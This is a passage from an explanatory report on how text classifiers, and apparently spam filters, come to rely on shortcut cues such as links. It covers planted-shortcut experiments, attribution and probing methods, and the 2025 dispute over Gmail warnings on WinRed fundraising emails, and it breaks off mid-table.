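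In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in the training data of classifiers that decide whether a social media account belongs to a person or a bot. For this part of the study, they chose training accounts so that a cue always matched the label, and left the text unchanged. For sentiment, every bot wrote positive posts and every human wrote negative ones. They repeated the experiment with emotions, topics and expressed values, using other classifiers to assign accounts to each group.

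They tested the detectors on two sets of accounts. In the balanced set, the cue was unrelated to the label. In the reversed set, the cue always pointed the wrong way, so that, for example, all bots were negative and all humans positive. As a control, they trained the same detector on an equally large random sample. The table gives the average accuracy over the four cues for the detector based on RoBERTa:

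| Dataset | Random training, balanced test | Planted cue, balanced test | Planted cue, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Cresci-2017 | 90% | 73% | 49% |
| Twibot-20 | 68% | 53% | 13% |

In the reversed test, every error means the detector gave the label the cue suggested. Accuracy was lowest for sentiment on Twibot-20, at 5%, so the detector followed the misleading cue for 95% of the accounts. After random training, its accuracy on the same accounts was 68%.

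The planted cue did the most damage where the detector had little other evidence to use. Bots in Cresci-2015 are easy to detect, and planting a topic cue there lowered accuracy on the reversed test only from 98.5% to 94.1%. In Twibot-20, the detector was right only about two-thirds of the time without a planted cue, and it relied almost entirely on the cue when one was added. Similarly, a spam classifier should be most likely to depend on links when the rest of the message provides little evidence, as in the one-line messages Graham predicted.

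Zheng and colleagues report an average relative fall in accuracy of 32%, which includes detectors that also use the network of connections between accounts. For detectors that use only text, the average fall was 33%, with 50% on the reversed tests and 17% on the balanced ones. The balanced figure better indicates what would happen if a correlation disappeared in practice. A complete reversal is unlikely outside an experiment, but it makes reliance on the cue easy to see.

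### Planted shortcuts in misinformation detection

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to seven misinformation detectors, using 16 datasets. The first tests used existing texts, selected so that sentiment, style, topic or predictability of wording was paired with different labels in training and testing. In the worst case, the accuracy of a detector based on the language model DeBERTa fell to 0%.

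That figure comes from a dataset of short factual claims, where the detector can't tell true from false without knowing the facts. After random training, its accuracy was 46.7%, about the same as guessing. So the planted style was the only useful information in the training data, and the detector followed it every time, even when it indicated the wrong label. On one of the news datasets, where the detector was already 98.4% accurate, the same kind of cue made no difference.

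In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite the texts to plant cues directly. For example, it could rewrite one class in simple words and the other in complex words, with the pairing changed for the test. These are the average accuracies over the 16 datasets:

| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9% | 19% |
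| Formal or informal tone | 9% | 7% |
| Simple or complex words | 7% | 6% |
| Young or old author | 73% | 75% |
| Male or female author | 74% | 74% |

The author's age and gender had little effect, but Llama 3 probably failed to plant these cues, so the result doesn't show that detectors are unaffected by them. When experts tried to identify the cues in the rewritten texts, their agreement with the intended cue was nearly perfect for sentiment, tone and word choice (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and close to chance for age and gender (0.04). An experimenter who plants a cue should check that it is present before drawing conclusions from its lack of effect on a classifier.

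Wan and colleagues also describe language models used without additional training as robust, because their accuracy hardly changed. These models had never seen the training data with the planted cues, so they had no chance to learn the shortcuts. Their accuracy on the original texts was also already low, at 54% and 59%, so it had little room to fall.

A separate check supports the claim that the trained detectors had learned the cue. After training on texts with planted sentiment, the DeBERTa detector became much better at telling positive from negative texts in two unrelated datasets, without being trained to do so. An equivalent spam test would check whether a classifier trained with planted links can tell messages with links from those without.

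### Worst-group accuracy and a planted writing style

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) planted a weaker cue that had exceptions. They had a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews in either Generation Z slang or the style of Shakespeare. In the strongest version, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the weakest version, each style was equally common among positive and negative sentences. The test sentences had random styles.

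They judged the classifiers by worst-group accuracy. This divides the test data into groups by label y and cue a, and takes the lowest accuracy in any group:

WGA = min over (y, a) of accuracy(y, a)

For links and spam, the four groups are spam with links, spam without links, ham with links and ham without links. The classifier imagined earlier mislabels only the two ham messages with links, so it is 99.96% accurate on the SMS Spam Collection, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Accuracy on two messages can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a useful test needs far more ham with links.

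Kasa and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. BERT, as a discriminative classifier, learns directly which label goes with a text. The language model GPT-2 served as a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and chooses the label with the highest total:

log P(x | y) = Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, y)

where xⱼ is the j-th token. With the 90/10 cue, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and nearly zero for GPT-2.

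GPT-2 may have done worse because the formula adds up small differences across tokens, and a writing style affects almost every word. If each of 30 tokens is 0.2 log units more probable under the label that usually goes with the style, the total is 6 units, and a single clear sentiment word contributing 3 units can't outweigh that. A link is only one part of a message, so it might not dominate a generative classifier in the same way.

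The two models also differ in architecture and general training, so this comparison can't establish that the generative method is responsible. To isolate the method's effect, Kasa and colleagues used artificial data and two small networks of nearly equal size, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters. The generative network again had the lower worst-group accuracy. The distinction between generative and discriminative methods matters for spam because naive Bayes filters are generative and logistic regression filters are discriminative. But generative filters may not always be the weaker ones, since Lowd and Meek found their discriminative filter easier to defeat.

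Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, which can't be right as described. If styles were random in the test, the four groups would be about the same size, and a model with 0% accuracy in one group could reach at most 75% overall. The test data may have had the same 90/10 mixture as the training data, because a classifier that looked only at style would get exactly 90% on that mixture. This would not change the worst-group results, but it would mean the overall accuracy is no evidence of how well the models cope when the correlation disappears.

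### What a known answer adds

Planted shortcuts let an experimenter check whether an edit test can detect reliance on a feature. The experimenter trains one classifier on data where the planted feature predicts the label and another on data where it doesn't. A good edit test should show a large effect in the first classifier and little or none in the second. Researchers also use planted shortcuts to grade methods that explain a model's predictions, which the next section covers.

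To plant a link shortcut, she could first remove every link from a collection of emails. In one copy of the training data, she would add harmless links to 90% of the spam and 10% of the ham. In another, she would add them to half of the spam and half of the ham. After training a classifier on each copy, she would add and remove links in the same new messages and compare the flip rates. Because the same links would appear in spam and ham, any difference would come from the presence of links and not from which links were used.

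Even then, the experimenter knows only that the cue was available. The classifier may have found a better cue, as it did with topics in Cresci-2015, so a second check, such as a reversed test, is useful.

The size of an effect from a planted cue may not carry over to natural cues, which are usually less informative. The cues in *Bot Meets Shortcut* matched the label in every training example, so they removed all uncertainty about it. The 90/10 style cue removes 53% of the uncertainty, and links in the SMS Spam Collection remove only about 9%. Selecting clear cases also makes a planted cue easier to learn. Zheng and colleagues left out accounts with neutral or mixed posts, which real data would include.

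A rare cue can still have a strong effect when it occurs, as links did in the ten-message test. Planted cues are therefore better for checking whether a test works than for predicting how much a particular spam filter relies on links.

### Attempts to remove the reliance

All three studies that tried to reduce reliance on natural or planted shortcuts had some success, but none of their methods worked everywhere. Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules from UNMASK to sort training texts into groups, balanced the groups, and retrained only the last layer of each model, a method called deep feature reweighting. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72% and RoBERTa's from 56% to 72%, while BERT's average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A previous study that used human labels for the groups had reached 70%.

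On MNLI, the same method lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. Another method did better on MNLI. It trains the main model alongside a small one whose only input is whether each rule is true, so that the main model gains less from learning the shortcuts. It also gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of rule and label. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words are misleading, this second method raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65%.

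Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite posts to change the cue but keep whatever distinguished bots from humans. They then replaced about half of the training accounts' posts with these counterfactual versions. In the worst case, the sentiment cue on Twibot-20, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 5% to 29%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on pairs of original and rewritten posts raised it to 42%, still worse than guessing. On the balanced test, accuracy after fine-tuning was 58%, compared with 69% for a detector trained without the planted cue.

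Wan and colleagues rewrote the texts both before training and before each prediction. Paraphrasing raised BERT's average accuracy from 7% to 63% when the planted cue was word choice. For sentiment, summaries worked best, but accuracy only rose from 9% to 40%. Relative gains can be misleading when the starting accuracy is so low. The largest one they report, 838%, is a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. When the planted cue had done little harm, as with the author's age, paraphrasing lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 points.

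For a spam classifier, the simplest counterfactual training data would be copies of ham messages with harmless links added and the ham label kept. Rewriting messages before each prediction could mean replacing every link address with the same neutral token. A link to a library and a link to a phishing page would then look the same, so the classifier couldn't learn which domains to distrust.

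## Explanations and measurements inside the model

Anyone with access to a classifier's weights can also examine the model's internals for reliance on links. Feature attribution scores each word's contribution to a prediction. Probing tests whether the presence of a link in a message can be detected from the model's internal numbers. Internal intervention removes or replaces those numbers and measures the effect on the output. Only intervention directly tests whether the classifier uses the link, and its most precise form still requires edited messages.

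### A score for every word

Since a neural network has no fixed weight for a link, attribution methods estimate one for each message. For the invented message about a parcel fee, LIME would make a thousand or more copies with random words hidden, run the classifier on each, and fit a linear formula that predicts the spam probability from the words still visible. The web address's weight in that formula is its score. SHAP adds the words to the message one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how much each word changes the output.

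These scores don't predict the effect of an edit. Suppose a classifier gives a spam probability of 1 to any message with a link, the word "free" or both, and 0 to all others. If a message has both, deleting the link changes nothing. SHAP still gives the link a score of 0.5, because in half of the orders in which the two features can be added, the link comes first and raises the probability from 0 to 1. LIME gives the same score if it weights all four combinations of the two features equally. The attribution is useful here because an experimenter who deleted only the link would miss its role.

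LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output f would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. The simplest score is the length of the gradient for each word. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over m steps between an uninformative baseline b, such as a row of mask tokens, and the real message x:

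IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

The averaging helps because small changes to the input barely change a confident classifier's probability. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999.

Developers of spam and phishing detectors already use such scores. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) passes the words that LIME ranks highest to a small language model, which writes an explanation for the user. *X-MAP* (2026) compares a message's SHAP values with those of correctly classified messages and treats a large difference as a sign of misclassification. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP to investigate why phishing detectors built on large language models fail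 on unfamiliar email. All three uses depend on accurate scores, but different explanation methods often disagree about the same message.

### Grading attribution with planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example of this disagreement. For one sentence from a film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts and checked whether each method found them.

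Researchers added invented tokens to three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on a token that counted only when another was present, or on the order of two tokens. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The models trained on the altered data therefore used the planted tokens to classify these texts.

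Precision here is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked one or two. The table averages it over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, using a favourable setting for each method:

| Method | BERT | LSTM (an older type of network) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

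No method was best for both models, and small choices in how a method was applied affected the results. For example, averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision to about 0.4. All figures come from a single training run of each model.

Two-token shortcuts are the better comparison for links, because a tokenizer splits an address into many pieces that mean little alone. On BERT, LIME's precision fell from 0.99 for single tokens to 0.75 for pairs, while the precision of the gradient's length stayed at 0.97. But the gradient's length is never negative, so it can't show whether a link makes a message look more like spam or ham.

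### Why decoding a link doesn't prove its use

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal numbers. To probe a spam filter based on DistilBERT, an experimenter would train the probe on the numbers that represent each whole message to tell messages with links from those without.

A probe can score well even if the model keeps no separate record of links. In the SMS Spam Collection, a probe that always answered "no link" would be 98% accurate. Using equal numbers of messages with and without links prevents this, but a probe could still score well by detecting spam instead of links. If the internal numbers contained only the filter's verdict, and that verdict was always correct, a probe that answered "link" for all spam would be right about 98% of the messages with links and 88% of those without, an average of 93%.

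A model can also contain such a record without using it. For example, the filter might reduce each message to two numbers, *a* for the presence of a link and *t* for pushiness, and then compute the score 5*t* − 2. A probe could recover the value of *a* perfectly, even though changing *a* would never change the score.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in BERT as it predicted words. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's internal numbers, then removed the direction the probe used. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was 94% accurate.

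| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

The probe could tell where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing it lowered the score by less than 1 point. Part of speech was about as easy to decode, but removing it lowered the score by 32 points. The control matters in the last row, where removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was almost as damaging.

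Removing a link direction from a spam filter may damage the filter even if it ignores links. Nearly all messages with links in the SMS Spam Collection are spam, so a probe may find a direction that means "spam" rather than "link". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) notes a similar risk when removing parts of GPT-2, since this may also remove information other than the property of interest. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the property back to the model as a separate input and retraining the last step. If accuracy recovers, the property accounts for the damage. An experimenter could also add links to ham messages until links are equally common in both classes, and then train the probe.

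### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a planted shortcut through GPT-2 from the input to the answer. They shortened film reviews to two sentences, and planted one actor's name only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. About 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or 72, contained a planted name. They then tested roughly 10,000 reviews with the original name and with each planted name. GPT-2's accuracy, averaged over four training runs, was:

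| | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Negative reviews | 33% | 70% | 87% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Accuracy fell by 72 points when planted names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, and by 19 points when 10% of the reviews with a planted name had the opposite label.

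The 108 messages with links in the SMS Spam Collection are therefore probably enough for a classifier to learn a similar rule. The rule may help less with spam, though, because spam classifiers are much more accurate than GPT-2 was on the original reviews (77%).

To find out how the name affected the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a form of internal intervention that takes three runs:

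1. GPT-2 processes a positive review containing the name from negative reviews.
2. It processes a copy with a random name of the same gender and token count, and the software stores the output of every component.
3. It processes the first version again, but one component's output comes from the second run.

If the third run makes the answer more positive, that component carried some of the name's influence. The answer was measured as the difference between GPT-2's scores for its two possible labels, averaged over 200 reviews.

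Three attention heads stood out, one in the last of GPT-2's twelve layers and two in the layer before. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended more to the planted name and added evidence for a label at the end of the text, where GPT-2 predicts the label. A second round of patching showed that they depended on earlier components that process each word separately, especially those in the first layer. Transferring only this pathway from a run with the planted name to a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest of the effect must have come through other pathways.

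Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its numbers at the name reflect only the words up to that point, and the heads take evidence for a label from there without the rest of the review. The heads are in the last two layers, so the decision is early only in terms of position in the text. A link often comes at the end of a message, where the numbers can reflect everything before it. A head that takes its evidence from the link might therefore have a sound basis for the label, drawn from the whole message.

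### An attribution method built on attention heads

From these findings, Eshuijs and colleagues developed Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label. It then scores each token i:

HTAᵢ = Σ Aᵢ × Lᵢ, summed over the selected heads

where Aᵢ is the attention that the head pays to the token from the end of the text, and Lᵢ is how strongly the information it would copy from there favours one label over the other. A token scores highly only if the head attends to it and finds evidence for a label there.

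One test compared HTA, LIME and Integrated Gradients on two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with a planted name and one with a random name. HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the shortcut. It also needs only one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

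Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than 1 point. The loss almost disappeared for positive reviews, but the model was still 11 points less accurate on negative reviews with the misleading name than on those with the original one.

HTA tends to give its highest score to the last piece of an expression. In the rating "4/10", it scores "10" above "4" because GPT-2 has not processed the whole rating until it reaches "10". An experimenter should therefore add up the scores of all the pieces of a web address. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that a full stop can also score highly merely because it holds information about the preceding sentence. They tested HTA only on actor names, so it is unknown whether it would work as well for links.

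### Sparse autoencoders and the effect of removing a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, called latents, chosen from thousands. Many latents respond to something recognizable, so one might respond to web addresses and reveal that the classifier relies on links as a shortcut.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including one of spam text messages, where the probes were trained to detect spam, not links. The researchers chose the best method for each dataset using validation data. Adding latent probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered average test performance, and brought no average gain when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

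A latent exposed a shortcut in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and it separated the two groups fairly well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found this shortcut with an ordinary logistic regression, by running it on other text and looking at what it responded to most. Latents can also be narrower than they seem. One for the phrase "living room" worked almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation. Similarly, a latent for "http" could miss bare domains.

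Even the right latent may have little effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared a latent's discovery score, which reflects how closely its activity tracks the model's behaviour, with the effect of removing it. In an illustrative example they chose afterwards, a model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40.

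They estimate the effect of an intervention as

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

where Δ is the change to the internal numbers, ∇F is the output's sensitivity to each of them, and E is the average over texts. Across four language models, this estimate gave the right direction for 91% to 97% of the removals that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right for 17% to 35%. The probes' figures are so low partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probes could not detect latents that were active only earlier in the text. The gradient estimate has limits too, and became unreliable for very large changes. None of the tasks involved spam.

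Their mathematical argument also applies when every link comes with the words "click here" and the classifier uses only those words. The classifier's output rises whenever its internal feature for links is active, so a probe gives that feature a large weight, even though changing the feature alone doesn't affect the output. Adding more messages of the same kind can't correct the probe, because the links never vary independently of the phrase.

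### What each method needs and adds

| Method | Access needed | Computation | What it adds to an edit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP | Output probabilities | Often 1,000 or more runs per message | Cues that nobody thought to edit, including redundant ones |
| Gradient length | Weights | One run and one gradient | A quick ranking of tokens, without a direction |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 100 or more gradients | Scores with a direction, which depend on the baseline |
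| HTA | Weights | One run | The heads that carry the evidence, as well as the tokens |
| Probe | Internal numbers and labelled examples | One run per message, plus training | Whether the information is available at a given layer |
| Removing a direction | Ability to change internal numbers | One altered run per message, plus probes | Whether later layers use the information |
| Path patching | The same, plus edited messages | One altered run per component | The route from the link to the prediction |

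An experimenter with full access could use attribution to choose which features to edit, run the edit test, and then use patching to locate the cause of any effect. Attribution is most useful at the start, because an edit test covers only the features someone thought of. If editing the links changes the spam probabilities, patching can identify components to switch off or retrain.

A probe is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If a linear probe can't detect links in the inputs to a linear final step, that step probably doesn't use link presence. If the probe fails on an earlier layer, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

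An outsider testing a commercial mail filter usually has none of the access listed in the table.

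## Paired emails sent to Gmail

An outsider can test a filter by sending it two emails that differ only in a link and recording what happens to each. The best-known test of this kind on a working filter dates from June and July 2025. Targeted Victory, a consultancy for Republican campaigns, reported that Gmail put a warning on emails with a Republican donation link but not on otherwise identical emails with a Democratic one. The claim led to a letter from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

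### The Targeted Victory test

The two links led to WinRed, an online fundraising platform for Republican campaigns, and ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Both versions contained a link, so this tested the effect of changing the link, not of removing it.

Targeted Victory described the test in a memo, which the New York Post reported on 13 August 2025. According to PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam*, the firm sent two fundraising messages through Gmail that it said differed only in their link. Gmail delivered the ActBlue version and flagged the WinRed one. The firm added that Gmail also flagged messages with Donald Trump's and congresswoman Elise Stefanik's links, but not those with the Democratic National Committee's.

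PJ Media and the conservative news site Townhall give these details of the design:

| Feature | What the firm reported |
|---|---|
| Emails | Two identical messages, with the same result for several links; no total |
| Receiving accounts | No number |
| Order of sending | Nothing |
| Sender | Sent through Gmail; no address or domain |
| Outcome | A warning, and "in many cases" the spam folder |

Gmail might treat two identical emails differently by chance, so the test needs several pairs. If chance alone decided which email in a pair got the warning, three pairs would all give the same result a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³). It takes six pairs to bring that below 5%. The order matters too, because if the WinRed email always came second, Gmail may have flagged it for being nearly identical to a message it had just received.

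Townhall also quotes the firm's claim that the problem occurred in other vendors' campaigns and in personal Gmail accounts. Such reports make a fault in Targeted Victory's own systems less likely, but they can't show that the WinRed link was responsible unless those vendors also sent a matching email with an ActBlue link.

The outcome is also unclear. Townhall reports that the WinRed version received a warning and went to spam. A recipient can still read an email that has a warning on it in the inbox, but may never look in the spam folder.

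### Two Google Docs and a banner

Targeted Victory filmed one of its comparisons. Reason magazine's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* objects mainly that neither email in the video links to a fundraising platform. The first links to a Google Doc that contains a WinRed link, and the second links to a different Google Doc that contains an ActBlue link. Gmail put a banner reading "This message seems dangerous" on the first email only. Both emails were in the inbox, and the video doesn't show any email going to spam.

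Linking to Google Docs makes the result hard to interpret. Both links have the same domain, so a blocklist lookup would give the same answer for both, and SURBL tells its users not to look up google.com. If WinRed's reputation caused the warning, Gmail must have checked the links inside the document. This is possible because Google hosts the documents, but Gmail may have reacted to something else about that document, such as its age or a user's report. The emails were also named differently, "WR Hyperlink Test" and "AB Hyperlink Test". If those were the subject lines, the link was not the only difference. A cleaner test would use one document and change only the link inside it.

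Reason repeated the test with Google Docs and then with direct links to WinRed and ActBlue. Gmail flagged none of the emails. The Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper, also saw no warnings when it tried.

These attempts are weak evidence against the original result, because Gmail's filter may have changed in the meantime. SURBL removed WinRed from its blocklist on 20 August, according to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*. Reason published its article in the week after the FTC letter of 28 August and gives no date for its tests. If Reason ran them after the removal, it would have found no warnings even if the blocklist had caused the warnings in July. Nobody outside Google can rerun the test on the Gmail filter of July 2025, as an experimenter could with a saved copy of a classifier.

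### Google's replies and the FTC letter

Targeted Victory complained to Google on 30 June, after hearing from its clients. The firm says Google's support staff first blamed local settings. *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), a letter from the FTC's chairman, quotes the New York Post in a footnote. According to the newspaper, the support team acknowledged in a 22 July email that Gmail treated links to WinRed as "suspicious" and showed users a red warning banner.

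That reply is better evidence than the video because it doesn't depend on how Targeted Victory designed its test. But the only source for it is a newspaper's description of a screenshot, and the quoted passage mentions a banner but not the spam folder.

Google denied any political bias. Its spokesman José Castañeda said the filters apply equally to all senders, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*. Another spokesperson, Jenn Crider, said in a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2025) that the signals include whether people mark an email as spam and whether an advertising agency sends many emails that people often mark as spam. Applying one rule to everyone can still produce unequal results, so Google's statements are compatible with a real difference between the two links.

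On 28 August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He understood from "recent reporting" that Gmail routinely blocked messages from Republican senders but not similar ones from Democrats. He warned that this might violate the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under that law, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson raised the possibility of an investigation but, as Axios noted, did not announce one.

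Ferguson's accusation concerns Republican senders, but the Targeted Victory test changed the link. If the firm sent both emails from the same address, the test can't show how Gmail treats different senders. Besides the New York Post article, Ferguson cites a lawsuit by the Republican National Committee, a 2018 report on Alphabet executives' dismay at Trump's election, and a comment from two Republican campaign committees. According to Reason, the committees claim in that comment that only 30% of one committee's emails reached Gmail users' primary inboxes, but they give neither a source nor a figure for Democrats.

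Google's written reply to the FTC was more specific. Le Mahieu's *Google Promises Change After ‘Abuse List’ Labeled GOP Emails ‘Dangerous’* quotes Anne Wall, Google's head of federal government affairs, who wrote that SURBL's listing of the fundraising organization "combined with other signals" to cause the warning. SURBL's list was one of hundreds of signals, and Google said it had since stopped using the list.

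If Wall's account is correct, Targeted Victory was right that the link affected how Gmail treated the email. Google disagrees with the firm about why the link had that effect.

### Spamtraps and WinRed's reputation

SURBL says it made the listing because emails with WinRed links kept arriving at its spamtraps. A spamtrap is an address that nobody uses for correspondence, so mail sent to it is usually unsolicited. Krebs on Security (2025) interviewed SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, and Atro Tossavainen of Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that also runs spamtraps. Both said their traps received far more WinRed mail than ActBlue mail. Dijkxhoorn added that SURBL doesn't care whether the content is political.

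Krebs on Security describes a nearly fourfold increase in WinRed's spamtrap hits in the last week of July 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* reports this as four times ActBlue's rate. The wording in Krebs on Security could also mean that WinRed's hits had nearly quadrupled since earlier weeks.

On either reading, the figure is a count of hits, not a share of all emails sent. Suppose WinRed campaigns sent 4 million emails in a week and ActBlue campaigns sent 1 million, and one in 10,000 from each side reached a trap. WinRed would have 400 hits and ActBlue 100, even though both sides were equally careful about their mailing lists.

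The dates also limit what the fourfold figure can explain:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Targeted Victory complains to Google |
| 22 July | Google's support team acknowledges the warnings |
| Last week of July | Koli-Lõks records the high number of WinRed hits |
| 13 August | The New York Post reports on the memo |
| 20 August | SURBL removes WinRed from its list |
| 28 August | Ferguson writes to Alphabet |

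The high count in late July came after the first warnings, so it can't have caused them. Dijkxhoorn's claim that WinRed had consistently sent mail more aggressively than ActBlue fits the dates better, but it is not backed by figures. The most useful missing fact is the date SURBL added WinRed to its list. If Gmail's warnings began before then, something other than the listing must have caused them.

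A hit doesn't always mean that a campaign bought or collected addresses without permission. Tossavainen said many of his company's traps use old .com, .net and .org domains that may once have belonged to Americans. Some of those addresses could have been on a supporter list years ago. This doesn't explain Dijkxhoorn's evidence as well. Many of SURBL's trap domains appear publicly only in domain registration records, so a sender would have to harvest the addresses or buy a list from someone who had.

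WinRed rejects the blocklists' explanation. Its *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* accuses Spamhaus and SURBL of labelling Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering", but gives no source for the phrase. SURBL is defending its reputation and WinRed its income, so comparing how SURBL treated other domains with similar numbers of trap hits would be a fairer check than relying on either side's account.

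Spam Resource's *FTC* (2025) considers the trap data trustworthy but suggests that recipients' interest in a sender's emails also has an influence. This could explain why Republican mail does worse in general, but not why two emails from the same sender to the same person would be treated differently, unless Gmail also records how users react to the linked domain.

WinRed says that about 7,000 campaigns use its platform. If they all link to the same domain, they share its reputation. A campaign that emails only its own subscribers could get a warning because other campaigns emailed purchased lists. Listings of hacked websites raise a similar problem, and SURBL advises filters to treat those listings as only part of a score. Campaigns could avoid some of the risk by using links on their own domains.

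SURBL's list may not be the only reason for warnings about WinRed. In March 2026, after Google had stopped using the list, Townhall reported a Gmail warning on an email from the National Republican Senatorial Committee. According to the warning, the linked site, a WinRed page, had hosted phishing sites before. This is a single reported case, but the reason given was phishing rather than unsolicited mail.

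### From an effect to its cause

Suppose that Targeted Victory had run a flawless test, with hundreds of pairs that differed only in the link. The result would establish that link identity affects Gmail's decision, but not why. Gmail's treatment of an email can be written as

g(m, R(d))

where m is the message without its link, d is the link's domain, and R(d) is everything the filter has on record about that domain. Replacing WinRed with ActBlue leaves m unchanged but changes both d and R(d). A bad record could come from spamtrap hits, user complaints, a phishing page or a deliberate rule against Republicans, and the test would look the same in each case.

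These causes lead to different predictions, which further tests could check:

| Possible cause | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| A blocklist entry | The warnings start and stop with the listing, and other listed domains get them too |
| User complaints | ActBlue links also get warnings if complaints about them rise to the same level |
| A past phishing page | Non-political domains with a similar history get the same warning |
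| A rule against Republicans | Republican platforms with clean records get warnings, and Democratic ones with bad records don't |

Warnings seem to have stopped after SURBL removed WinRed from its list, which fits the first row. But nobody is known to have sent the same emails just before and just after 20 August, and Google may have changed other parts of its filter in those weeks.

Political intent is the hardest cause to establish from outside Google. A federal judge dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit because he found no facts from which to infer hostility or bad faith, and the Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint. Both decisions came before the 2025 test, so they don't settle what happened that summer. Swapping the links wouldn't have provided evidence of intent, because it can't show why people at Google designed the filter as they did.

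An example without any politics shows how weak a warning is as evidence of hostility. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Gmail doesn’t like YouTube*, describes a small test by Loops, a company that sends marketing emails for its customers. Some customers' emails to Gmail users were going to spam with a phishing warning, and all of them contained shortened YouTube links. Loops tested three domains, each with and without link tracking, which sends the reader through a redirect address to count the click:

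| Domain | Without tracking | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| google.com | Inbox | Inbox |
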